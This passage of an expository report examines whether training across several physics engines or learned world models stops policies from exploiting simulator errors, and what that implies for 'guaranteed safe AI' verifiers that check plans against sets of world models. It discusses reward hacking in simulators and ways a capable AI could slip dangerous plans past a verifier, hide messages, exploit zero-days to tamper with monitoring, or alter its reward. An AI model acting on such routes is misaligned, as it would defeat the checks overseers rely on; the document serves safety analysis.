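gap(T) = max over π of | J_T(π) − J_real(π) |.

A mixture of N engines with weights w₁ to w_N, which add up to 1, is

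T_mix(s′ | s, a) = w₁T₁(s′ | s, a) + … + w_N T_N(s′ | s, a),

and the claim is that gap(T_mix) is no larger than the smallest gap(Tᵢ).

Each engine is a point in a space of possible dynamics, as is reality. Changing the weights moves the mixture within the engines' convex hull, which is the line segment between two engines or the triangle between three. The proof bounds an engine's gap by a constant times its distance from reality. If some point in the hull is closer to reality than every engine is, the mixture at that point has a smaller bound than any single engine.

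Training across different physics engines adds protection only if the engines are wrong in different directions. Suppose a real foot slips on 30% of steps, while two engines make it slip on 40% and 50%. Any mixture of the two gives a slip rate between 40% and 50%, so no mixture is closer to reality than the better engine alone.

It also requires the right weights. Suppose the real foot slips on 10% of steps, and the two engines give 0% and 50%. Weights of 80% and 20% match the real rate exactly. Equal weights give 25%, which is off by 15 points and so worse than using the no-slip engine alone, which is off by 10. The proof uses the best weights, but an engineer would need measurements from the real robot to find them.

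Even then, the proof compares upper bounds on the gaps. An engine's actual gap can be much smaller than its bound if the engine is far from reality in a situation that hardly affects the return. To draw conclusions about the actual gaps, the proof assumes that some policy's error comes arbitrarily close to the bound for the best engine, which may not be true.

The most serious problem is that the theorem describes a different kind of mixture from the one PolySim trains on. In T_mix, chance picks an engine again at every time step. In training, each episode runs from start to finish in one engine. Take a task with two steps that pays 1 if the foot slips on exactly one of them:

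| Simulation | Chance of exactly one slip | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Engine that never slips | 0 | 0 |
| Engine that always slips | 0 | 0 |
| One engine per episode, half of the episodes each | 0 | 0 |
| New choice of engine at every step, half each | ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ | 0.5 |

If the real foot slips half the time, independently at each step, the real return is 0.5. The mixture in the theorem then matches reality exactly, while training with one engine per episode gives as large an error as training with either engine alone.

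Switching engines mid-episode would bring training closer to the theorem, but it is hard to do accurately because the new engine would have to take over the positions, velocities and contacts from the old one. Zhou and colleagues found that PhysX cannot exactly restore even its own saved state once bodies touch, and the restored motion drifts by millimetres to centimetres.

A weaker result holds for whole episodes. A policy's score averaged across the engines is off by at most the average of the engines' errors, and by less if some engines overrate the policy and others underrate it. The average is therefore never less accurate than the worst engine's score, though it can be less accurate than the best engine's.

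### Three engines are few

Parameter randomization can draw a million simulators, but only a few physics engines are in common use. The small number limits protection against exploits because PolySim trains for the average return. With n engines in equal shares, an exploit that works in only one and returns zero in the others still has a higher average than normal behaviour if its return in that one engine is more than n times the normal return. The exploit in the earlier example, which returned 60 against the normal gait's 10, would therefore still have the higher average with three engines.

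Training a policy to maximise its reward in the engine where it scores lowest would favour the gait over exploiting the bug, even with only two engines, as long as one of them lacks the bug. Nobody seems to have tried this with real physics engines.

A policy with memory could identify which engine it is running in and exploit that engine's errors. If engines differ enough that a policy trained in one fails in another, they probably also differ enough for an adaptive policy to tell them apart.

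Few physics engines are available, and one used for training can no longer serve as an independent test. A team with three engines might do better to train in two and keep the third for testing the finished policy. If the policy has learned an exploit that works in both training engines, only the third could reveal it before the policy runs on the robot.

### Errors that engines share

A second engine gives no protection against an error that both engines make, and engines can come to share errors in several ways.

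Simulators with different names often run on the same engine. Zhou and colleagues note that the robot benchmarks RoboTwin and ManiSkill use PhysX, as does Isaac Lab, while LIBERO and RoboCasa use MuJoCo. Isaac Lab can also run on a newer engine called Newton (unrelated to the older Newton engine that Collins and colleagues tuned). But according to Isaac Lab's *Newton Physics Integration*, this option relies mainly on MuJoCo-Warp, a version of MuJoCo's solver, so testing a MuJoCo-trained policy in Newton is not a very independent test.

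Two of PolySim's three training engines are also related. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes Isaac Sim's PhysX engine as an enhanced version of the one in Isaac Gym. Yet policies trained in Isaac Gym succeeded only 32% of the time in Isaac Sim, and policies trained in Isaac Sim succeeded only 14% of the time in Isaac Gym. Related engines can evidently behave very differently, perhaps because of their settings. They may still share bugs, since two engines can simulate most motions differently and make the same mistake in one calculation. A bug can also be specific to one version of an engine. For example, a later PhysX release greatly reduced the threshold that threw the can out of the basket.

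Engines from different developers can share code too. Le Lidec and colleagues list MuJoCo, Drake, Bullet and ODE as users of libccd, a free collision-detection library. A bug in that library could affect all four, even though they calculate contact forces differently. Bullet, ODE and PhysX also have their own versions of the same standard algorithm. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight methods for finding contact points, in which no method was correct in every test. They point out that a better contact solver cannot make up for wrong contact points.

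The engines also share assumptions. They usually treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid, model contact at a few points, and reduce friction to one or two coefficients. Beker and colleagues explain that practical contact models reproduce the effects of contact without simulating the microscopic processes that cause them. Even an engine that satisfied all three contact rules exactly would be wrong wherever the rules are only approximations. For instance, if a rubber foot grips better as it warms up, all engines that leave out temperature will fail to reproduce the change.

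A study by Collins and colleagues, which tuned five engines to recordings of a real robot arm, provides some evidence of a shared error. In two of the ten tasks, the arm moved without touching anything, so differences in contact forces could not have affected the results, yet these tasks had the largest errors after tuning. The best engine's error was about 0.1 on each, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 on the tasks with objects. The movements may have been harder to match, and three of the five engines were versions of Bullet. But a likely explanation is that all five simulations left out something about the real arm's motors, and training in all of them together would not have corrected that.

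## Does the method work when the simulators are learned from data?

Training a policy on many variants of a learned simulator has helped in several experiments, though most of them used a video game or a physics engine in place of the real world. The main weakness is that the variants are usually learned from the same recordings. If the recordings contain no falls, for example, perhaps none of the variants will predict one, and a policy that would topple the real robot can earn a high return in all of them.

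### How a learned simulator works

A learned simulator is a neural network that does the job of a physics engine. It learns from recordings of a robot's states, the actions it took, and the states that followed. In the version that Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) describe in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, a network f takes the current state s and the action a and predicts how much the state will change:

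predicted next state = s + f(s, a).

Training minimizes the average squared distance between the predicted and recorded next states. To simulate an episode, a program gives the network a starting state and the policy's action, then feeds the predicted state back in as the next input. The policy learns from these episodes by reinforcement learning, as it would in an engine.

Small errors in a learned simulator's predictions can grow because each prediction becomes the next input. If every step enlarges an existing error by 5%, the error is about 130 times as large after 100 steps.

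A physics engine's errors come from its equations and code, but a neural network's depend mostly on its training data. The network is usually accurate in situations like those in the data, but elsewhere its predictions can be almost anything.

Testing on held-out recordings doesn't solve this, because they cover the same kinds of situation as the training data. Kurutach and colleagues point out that training pushes the policy towards situations with little data, where the network's errors can make the policy look better than it is. When they trained a simulated swimmer using a single network as the simulator, the predicted return rose while the real return fell.

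Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the problem with one number, κ. It is the largest ratio between how often a policy gets into a situation and how often the recordings contain that situation. Under certain smoothness conditions,

| real return − simulated return | ≤ C × κ × average error on the recordings,

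where C is a constant. If a policy spends 10% of its time in situations that make up 0.1% of the recordings, κ is at least 100. If the recordings lack a situation altogether, κ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

### The agent that put out fireballs

In an early example, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a game-playing agent entirely inside a learned simulator. In their task, based on the video game Doom, the agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. Its score is the number of steps it survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each video frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die.

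Their longer account, *World Models* (not the 2026 survey of the same name), describes how the agent exploited this simulator. In some episodes, it moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball started to form, certain movements made it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy also received the second network's internal numbers, which made the simulator's errors easier to find, much as access to a game's memory would help a player cheat.

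Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulator more random. The second network predicts a probability for each possible next state, and the program draws the next state from those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
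| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The policy got a nearly perfect score there but did slightly worse in the real game than random play, which scores 210. More randomness helped up to a point, as it did in the wheeled-robot experiments of Jakobi and colleagues. But the policies with the highest simulated scores did worst in the real game, so the team needed real-game scores to find the best temperature.

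### Training on several networks

Raising the temperature adds noise to one simulator. Kurutach and colleagues instead trained an ensemble of several networks to make the same predictions. The networks learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting weights and the order in which they received it. At each simulated step, the program picked one network at random to predict the next state. Policy training continued as long as the policy kept improving in at least 70% of the networks. The policy then collected new data in the real environment, and the cycle started again.

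The experiments used six simulated robots, with MuJoCo standing in for the real environment. The method performed as well as the best methods that train directly in MuJoCo while using about a hundredth of the data. Performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant.

Picking a new network at every step worked better than keeping one for a whole episode. Switching at every step is the kind of mixture the PolySim theorem describes, and it is easy here because these networks need only the current state. Averaging the networks' predictions did not prevent overfitting, perhaps because the average is itself a single simulator.

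The experiment does not show how well an ensemble works without new data. If a policy exploited an error in the networks, it would fail in MuJoCo, the failure would be added to the training data, and the next networks could learn from it. A team that has only old recordings cannot correct its networks this way.

### Many simulators from one network

Training twenty networks takes about twenty times as much computing as training one. In *Dropout's Dream Land*, Wellmer and Kwok (2021) applied domain randomization to a learned simulator with less computing by using dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. Engineers normally use dropout only while a network is learning, to reduce overfitting, but Wellmer and Kwok also kept it on while the policy trained in the finished simulator.

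Each unit in the network had a 5% chance of being switched off while the network learned and a 10% chance while the policy learned, with a new selection at every step. Each selection changes the predictions a little, so it acts as a slightly different simulator. One round of policy training could involve more than a million of these simulators.

Wellmer and Kwok tested the method on the Doom task and on a car-racing game, and used the real games only to score the finished policies.

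| Training | Doom | Car racing |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 210 | −53 |
| One learned simulator | 849 | 388 |
| Average over several dropout selections | 798 | −53 |
| New dropout selection at every step | 933 | 610 |

Dropout helped a lot in car racing but only a little in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber's best Doom score, 1,092, is higher than the score with dropout, though Wellmer and Kwok could not reproduce it. Each score comes from one selected policy, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

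More tests on a slightly simplified version of the car-racing game suggest that the variety itself caused the improvement. Dropout raised the network's error on unseen recordings from 3.10 to 3.57, yet the policy's score rose from 399 to 625. When dropout was on only while the network learned, the policy scored −36. Adding a little random noise to the simulated states instead raised the score only to 455.

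Scores improved as the dropout rate during policy training increased, up to somewhere between 10% and 20%. Higher rates lowered scores, as overly wide randomization ranges can in a physics engine. When the network had learned without dropout, using dropout during policy training distorted the task so badly that the score fell to −43.

Wellmer and Kwok also tried two separately trained networks. Using one per episode gave 398, no better than a single network, and switching between them at every step gave −78. Their networks are recurrent, so each carries an internal state from one step to the next, in a form the other network can't use. Switching at every step therefore suits the simpler networks of Kurutach and colleagues better. With only two networks, the test is also weak evidence about larger ensembles.

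They suspect that dropout worked because it made the simulator's errors harder to exploit. That would explain the scores, but so would a policy that merely learned to leave more margin for error.

### An audit of a robot simulator

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) looks more directly at what policies do inside a learned simulator. It audits the Robotic World Model, which simulates the four-legged robot ANYmal D. A later version of the simulator predicts each next state with five output heads, which are small networks on top of a shared one. This version subtracts the disagreement between the heads from the policy's reward, to keep the policy away from situations that its training data doesn't cover well.

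The developers released a trained simulator and 200 seconds of simulated trotting data. Singh rebuilt the simulator from this data, trained policies in different versions of it, and ran the policies in a hand-built MuJoCo model of the robot.

Policies trained in three rebuilt single-network simulators earned returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79 in those simulators, where they fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes. In MuJoCo, they fell in all 80 of their episodes. A policy trained in the released simulator earned a return of only 2.07, but it fell in 10% of its MuJoCo episodes.

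The 200 seconds of trotting contain no falls, so the rebuilt networks had none to learn from. The failed policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recordings as those of the developers' own walking policy. Singh describes this as exploitation, since training found a region where the simulator was wrong in the policy's favour.

The disagreement between the released simulator's five heads was a good guide to where its errors were largest. After 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. But the disagreement greatly understated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the disagreement were well calibrated. To reach 68%, the spread would have to be 6.6 times as large for predictions one step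 ahead and 31 times as large for predictions 100 steps ahead, so no single weight on the penalty could correct it.

The penalty for disagreement can also give a policy a new way to raise its score. Singh trained another five-headed simulator on 6 million steps of MuJoCo data, half of it from episodes with varied physics. A policy trained in this simulator learned to end its episodes early, because the penalty outweighed the reward for walking. The average simulated episode shrank from 228 steps to 1. Singh traces part of this failure to two mistakes in the training setup.

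Making a simulator more accurate did not reliably make it better for training. Singh gave 18 copies of the released simulator a little extra training on MuJoCo data. All 18 then beat the original at predicting the robot's motion both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies. The improvement was mostly short-range, since only two copies were more accurate at 100 steps. However, one simulator trained from scratch beat the original at 100 steps, and the developers' policy, which never fell in the original, fell in 39% of its episodes in this new simulator.

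A more promising check was to take a policy that could already walk and run it in each simulator. This test gave two measures, how well the policy followed its commands and how much the heads disagreed. Each had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. However, both measures may just reflect how far a copy had moved from the original simulator, and the check requires a policy that already works.

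The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground and includes no tests on a physical robot. One independent researcher did all of it, mostly on a 2017 laptop. The policies had little training, and even the better ones often fell. The rebuilt simulators learned from about 0.1% as much data as the developers report using, so their failures don't show that a well-trained learned simulator would fail the same way. Every simulator that produced a walking policy was either the released one or a modified copy of it.

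### Why networks trained on the same data share errors

One reason for the overconfidence is that the five heads are hardly independent, since each shares 89% of its parameters with the others. Singh also trained five separate networks on the same data. Their disagreement was twice as well calibrated after 100 steps, but it still greatly understated the error.

Suppose that in some situation, network k makes an error of b + eₖ. Here b is the same for every network, while eₖ comes from that network's random start and averages zero, with variance σ². If K networks have independent random parts, the expected squared error of their average prediction is

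b² + σ²/K.

With b = 3 and σ = 1, this is 10 for one network, 9.2 for five and 9.05 for twenty, and it never falls below 9. The networks differ from one another by about 1, although all of them are wrong by about 3, because their disagreement depends only on σ and gives no information about b.

Missing data contribute to b, because every network lacks data for the same situations, and networks of the same design tend to fill such gaps in similar ways. Errors in the source of the data also contribute to b, such as the physics engine flaw behind HalfCheetah's cartwheels. Starting the training from different random weights changes only eₖ. Dropout has the same limitation, since every selection of units comes from one network trained on one set of recordings.

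Physics engines share errors too, but different teams wrote at least some of their equations and code. To get comparable variety from learned simulators, an engineer would probably have to train them on different recordings or build them in different ways. Even then, if no recording contained a fall, all the simulators might fail to predict one.

### Varying the data

Engineers can also vary the recordings by recording episodes in a randomized physics engine and training the learned simulator on those. The usual reasoning, given in the 2026 survey *World Models*, is that variation should force the network to learn real physical structure and ignore the quirks of one engine.

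Training a learned simulator on varied physics does not always seem to teach it the effects of that variation. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) trained a learned simulator on episodes with many different friction values. In the physics engine, the study's measure of motion error rose as friction fell, with a slope of −0.114 against friction. In the learned simulator, the slope was −0.026, which was statistically no different from zero or from the slopes of simulators trained at a single friction value. This result is suggestive at best, because the margin of error on the learned simulator's slope, from −0.123 to +0.076, also includes the physics engine's slope.

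*Beyond Domain Randomization* trains its learned simulator first on data from a randomized physics engine, with a short code describing the physical parameters as an extra input, and then on recordings from the real two-legged robot. The team recorded several policies, including earlier and noisier versions, because a network trained on only one policy can make plausible but wrong predictions about anything else. They also kept the new policy close to the old one during training so that it would stay within the range of the recordings.

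Learned simulators for robot arms often predict video, and some make errors that favour the policy even before any policy is trained in them. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted outcomes with those in a physics simulator for 240 action sequences from four policies. A baseline model often showed a completed task when the grasp had failed. According to the line fitted to its results, a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. With DreamTrue's own model, which had extra training on how different actions lead to different outcomes, the figure would be about 9%.

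Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, tested six video models trained on expert demonstrations. They replayed the same actions in a physics simulator and compared the robot's hand motions with those in the videos. All six models did worse on actions that an expert would not have taken. Adding such actions to the training data reduced the overall error by about a quarter for the model DreamDojo and by nearly half for Motus. This is better evidence for varied data than the friction result, though the comparison measured prediction error rather than exploitation.

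Other recent projects mostly try to limit how much a policy relies on bad predictions. *WoVR* (2026) shows a grasp that succeeds in the learned simulator and fails on the real robot. Its method starts simulated episodes from key moments in a task, so errors have less time to build up, and updates the simulator along with the policy. *HaWMPO* (2026) adds a separate model to reduce the influence of false predictions on training. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a policy learn from simulated experience only where the model has enough support. Domain randomization instead tries to prevent the policy from gaining reward by exploiting the simulator's errors.

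### Searching for the errors first

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against a separate policy that looks for its exploitable errors. The ideal simulator would minimize the largest gap between real and simulated return that any policy can produce. Since that is hard to compute, their method rewards the error-seeking policy for reaching situations in the real environment where the simulator predicts the next state badly. It adds the resulting data to the training set, retrains the simulator and repeats. Unlike enlarging an ensemble, this can reduce an error that all the simulators share, because it supplies the missing data. On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the hardest situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training on data that underrepresented them. In another test on four tasks, policies trained only in the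 resulting simulators came close to the best possible real return, while a baseline whose data came from a reward-seeking policy failed on three. However, the "real" environment in all of these tests was also simulated. On a physical robot, a policy that seeks out badly predicted situations could cause many falls and collisions, and the four-task test used a million steps of such data.

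## What does the robotics record suggest for planning over sets of world models?

Some AI safety researchers want to let a powerful AI act only on plans that are provably safe under every world model in a set. If one model contains an error, a plan that exploits it should fail the check in another model. Domain randomization relies on similar reasoning, so the robotics results are some evidence about whether the proposal would work. They are encouraging about errors that only some of the models contain, but discouraging about shared errors. However, the robotics experiments involved neither safety proofs over a set of models nor a planner as capable as the one in the proposal, so they bear on it only by analogy.

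### The proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then checks, ideally by formal proof, whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Only outputs that pass this check affect the world.

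The definition allows for a single world model, a set of them, or a probability distribution over them. With a set M, the strictest version accepts a plan π only if

P_m(harm | π) ≤ ε for every m in M,

where P_m is the probability according to model m and ε is the highest acceptable risk. The choice between a set and a distribution matters a lot. Suppose ε is 1%, and a plan is perfectly safe in 99 models but has a 60% chance of causing harm in the hundredth. Averaged over the models, the risk is 0.6%, so the plan passes. If it has to be safe in every model, it fails.

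Sets of world models are useful because people can't put a probability on everything. Uncertainty that can't be given probabilities is called Knightian, as opposed to Bayesian uncertainty, such as the roll of a die. When uncertainty is Knightian, the verifier has to cover every possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian. The world model would contain a range of things a person might do, and the plan would have to be safe for all of them.

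*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains the ideas of Dalrymple (known online as davidad), gives the existence of competing scientific theories as another reason for using several models. It recommends calculating the AI's expected score under whichever model makes that score lowest, which is the worst-case objective from robust control.

A set of models can also be infinite. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, objects that ordinary tests of an AI cover only a finite list of questions, and asks for a guarantee that holds for an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. A proof can provide this. For example, a delivery vehicle that brakes from speed v needs a distance of about

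v² / (2μg)

to stop, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is the strength of gravity. Suppose the vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and μ could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9. The distance only gets shorter as friction rises, so a single calculation at 0.3, which gives 17 metres, covers every value in the range. Domain randomization would sample values from the range and might never draw one close to 0.3.

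Real systems are rarely this simple. In the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple points to interval MDP abstraction, which divides a system's possible states into a finite number of cells and gives a range for the probability of moving from one cell to another.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not think domain randomization is enough by itself. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance each provides, and put tests that use domain randomization at level 3, below automated searches for failures. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the range of possible situations it has not covered.

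### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple started a research programme, also called Safeguarded AI, at the British funding agency ARIA to build a "gatekeeper" of this kind. In the 2024 plan, AI systems would help write the world models, and teams of people would audit them. AI would also train the controllers and search for proofs about them. Suggested demonstrations included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

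The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than expected, so the abilities the programme meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. In the current programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and concentrates on using AI to prove that software is correct. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects.

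Software is an easier case than robotics because a program's rules are written down exactly. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. This is good evidence that proofs can protect real machines from some attacks, but it provides little evidence about sets of world models because the proofs covered only the software, not the weather or the pilot.

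Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes a similar point about the Perseverance Mars rover. Its engineers proved that the landing software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. In an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

### How the two problems correspond

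| Domain randomization | Guaranteed safe AI |
|---|---|
| The family of simulators | The set of world models |
| The learning algorithm that searches for a policy | The AI that searches for a plan |
| High return in simulation | Proof of safety in the models |
| Success on the real robot | Safety in the world |
| Behaviour that earns reward only because a simulator is wrong | A plan that passes only because the models are wrong |

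In robotics, the learning algorithm gets its reward from the simulators, so training pushes the policy towards exploiting their errors. A verifier could instead check plans that an AI had made without any information about the verifier, so a dangerous plan would pass only by accident.

That protection weakens if the AI can keep trying. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes one dangerous plan in 10,000. An AI that submits ten such plans will almost certainly get none through, but one that submits 100,000 will get about ten through. Dalrymple's 2024 proposal also included a training loop to produce controllers that the verifier could certify. Training would then select partly for passing the check, much as training in robotics selects for simulated return.

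Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) proposes limiting the AI's choice by requiring it to prove that its solution is the only correct one. The AI could then either give that solution or decline to answer. Where this is too strict, the verifier could cap the amount of choice. A cap of ten bits, for instance, would let the AI choose among at most 1,024 equally likely plans.

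Ammann's rule is meant to stop an AI from hiding messages in its answers, but it should also make it harder to search for errors in the verifier's models. It would not help if the only correct solution were itself an exploit. For example, a faulty simulator may have exactly one fastest gait, and that gait may depend entirely on the fault.

### Reasons for optimism

A plan that depends on one model's error fails if the set includes a model without that error, as the exploit did under the worst-case objective in the made-up walking example. If each model independently has a 30% chance of containing the error, the plan's chance of passing every model is 30% with one model, 2.7% with three and 0.24% with five.

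The PolySim results with several physics engines fit this reasoning, but nobody measured whether those policies exploited fewer errors.

The robotics record is also evidence against the claim that only a nearly perfect model would be useful. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would take a complete physical simulation of a human body, with about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. But robots have succeeded with models that were crude in many respects. The puck-pushing arm coped with a packet of crisps that was not in any simulator, and OpenAI's robot hand turned a Rubik's Cube whose simulated version the team had barely calibrated.

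Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber on the bat. The team approximated it with three extra springs, which Ammann says was good enough for the robot to beat most people.

The table-tennis robot shows that a simplified model can be good enough for a difficult physical task. It is weaker evidence about safety, because a robot that misjudges one ball in ten can still win the match and because, as Ammann acknowledges, nobody has proved a limit on the error of the three-spring model.

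### Reasons for caution

Robotics provides little evidence about plans that have to be safe in every model. Roboticists usually train for average performance across simulators, and even EPOpt trained on the worst fraction of runs instead of the single worst simulator.

The success rates are also far too low, and the trials too few, to support a strong safety claim. If a policy succeeds in all of n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Jakobi's wheeled robot turned the right way in all 60 trials, so its failure rate could have been as high as nearly 5%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and most of the tests on real robots had between ten and forty attempts.

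Roboticists can also learn from failures, as the bicycle team did from its broken wheels, because the failures do little damage. A gatekeeper for a warehouse or a small part of a power grid could improve in the same way. If the harm is a pandemic or an AI that has copied itself to other computers, the first failure may be too severe to learn from.

*Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an Interconnects article by one of the HalfCheetah researchers, suggests another reason that exploitation is a milder problem for robots. A trick that depends on a simulator bug usually stops working on the real machine, and physical processes are slow compared with computers. Software agents often learn in the same digital environment where they will act, so any loophole they find there keeps working after training.

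### Wrong assumptions in real systems

In *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. They see the simulator bug behind this behavior as one form of a more general problem, a wrong assumption about the environment. They therefore consider simulator bugs relevant to the real world, even though its physics has no bugs.

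Designers make wrong assumptions about real systems too. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages traffic. Its designers may assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the traffic-routing software has no security flaws. A capable enough AI could find a flaw and use it.

Adding models does not help if they all share the same assumption. In the calculation above, five models let through only 0.24% of the plans that depended on an error. But if one in twenty of those plans depends on an error that all the models share, about 5% pass, whether the set contains five models or five thousand.

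A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* raises this problem for computer security. An AI that is forbidden to interfere with a screen showing which programs are running could still do so through a zero-day, a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. The commenter asks whether the world model would have to contain every such flaw. It would not if engineers had proved that the software and hardware were free of them, or if the model assumed that any unproved program might do anything. But a model that only describes how the software is meant to work would miss the flaw, and so would every other model in the set based on the same description.

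Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a simulated agent in a closed environment cannot change its own task, but an AI in the real world might. The reward or specification is stored on a computer or in people's heads, and the AI could influence either. None of the robot policies could rewrite its reward function or deceive its engineers, so the robotics record gives no evidence about whether a set of models would catch a plan to do either.

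### Stronger search

Krakovna and colleagues expect that a very good learning algorithm will sometimes find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Box surfing and the cheetahs' cartwheels fit this expectation, since they appeared only after very long training or better tuning of the planner. A set of models that works under today's robot training might therefore fail against a much stronger planner. It is unknown how quickly this danger grows as the search gets stronger.

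This matters for how much a proof is worth. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple rule for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most δ at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − δ)ⁿ.

With δ at one in a thousand, this is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps.

The rule is correct only if δ applies to the plan the AI will carry out, and a model's accuracy on ordinary behaviour is weak evidence that it does. Dann and colleagues warn that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial event, which a policy can learn to bring about repeatedly. If a planner could steer towards errors, as the failed policies did in the audit of the Robotic World Model, its plans would be much less safe than its model's average error rate suggests.

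Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the worry that the world is too complex to model by considering the most alarming scenarios, which involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans. They argue that if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too.

The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the people checking the plans would have those models. The policy can ride the bicycle over a gap, yet nobody could extract a usable theory of bicycles from its network. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves accept that it may be impossible to model human behaviour both accurately and understandably. They would handle this by covering a wide range of behaviour instead of predicting it exactly.

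### Can a set include what nobody modelled?

Ammann's main reply to critics is that a model can be safe to rely on without being precise. For example, a proof can use an upper bound of 50 degrees on a temperature, as long as the bound is true, without a prediction of the exact temperature. A model that allows for everything the real system might do, and perhaps much more, is called a sound over-approximation.

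This is an advantage over ordinary domain randomization, and it can deal with some shared errors. To allow for a robot's sagging battery without modelling it, an engineer could include every motor strength from 60% to 100% of normal in the set and let the strength change at any moment. A jump that needed full torque would then fail the check. The humanoids that trained with random torque disturbances and then walked on soft ground are some evidence that broad disturbances can stand in for effects nobody modelled, though those robots had no guarantee.

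Someone still has to decide what can vary across the models. Catching the bicycle's collisions with the stairs would have required models in which wheels can break, or a rule against hard impacts. Dann and colleagues note that many robust control methods require the range of possible dynamics in advance, and that this range is not available when the model is learned from data.

Ammann proposes screening viruses by checking whether they could get into a human cell, which avoids simulating a whole body. A program would pair every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and model each pair within a tiny patch of membrane. If no pair allowed entry, the virus could not infect anyone. But the check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work.

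If the models of those pairs were reliable, this would answer a question about infection without simulating 36 trillion cells. But Dickson mentions that someone could also do harm by using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a DNA sequence directly into human cells. A check on how viruses enter cells would not cover that route, no matter how cautious it was about the proteins.

A set that is too large causes the opposite problem, because there may be no useful plan that is safe in every model. If the delivery vehicle has to allow for ice, with friction as low as 0.1, its worst-case stopping distance rises from 17 to 51 metres, and it may have to drive so slowly that nobody wants to use it. Dalrymple accepts that this could happen but considers it the better way to fail. If the bounds are too loose, the system never leaves containment, and the result is "a flop rather than a foom", where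 "foom" means a runaway AI.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was at the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted, is much more pessimistic, and in a comment on Ammann's article calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. The braking example suggests that this is too strong for simple physical systems, but the objection is much harder to answer for an AI that deals with people through language. Ammann recommends the method for fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate, and does not claim that it suits chatbots.

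### A safety limit asks less than a high score

Another reply is that a plan only has to be safe, which is easier than performing a task well. Ammann would define safety as avoiding a list of forbidden states, and deal with performance separately. Dalrymple and colleagues add that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, leaving nothing further to gain.

An important difference from most robotics is that the plan only has to meet a limit. A simulated cheetah rewarded for speed can always earn more by exploiting an error further, but a vehicle that only has to stay on the road gains nothing by exceeding that requirement. If a normal plan already meets the limit, the AI doesn't need an exploit to pass.

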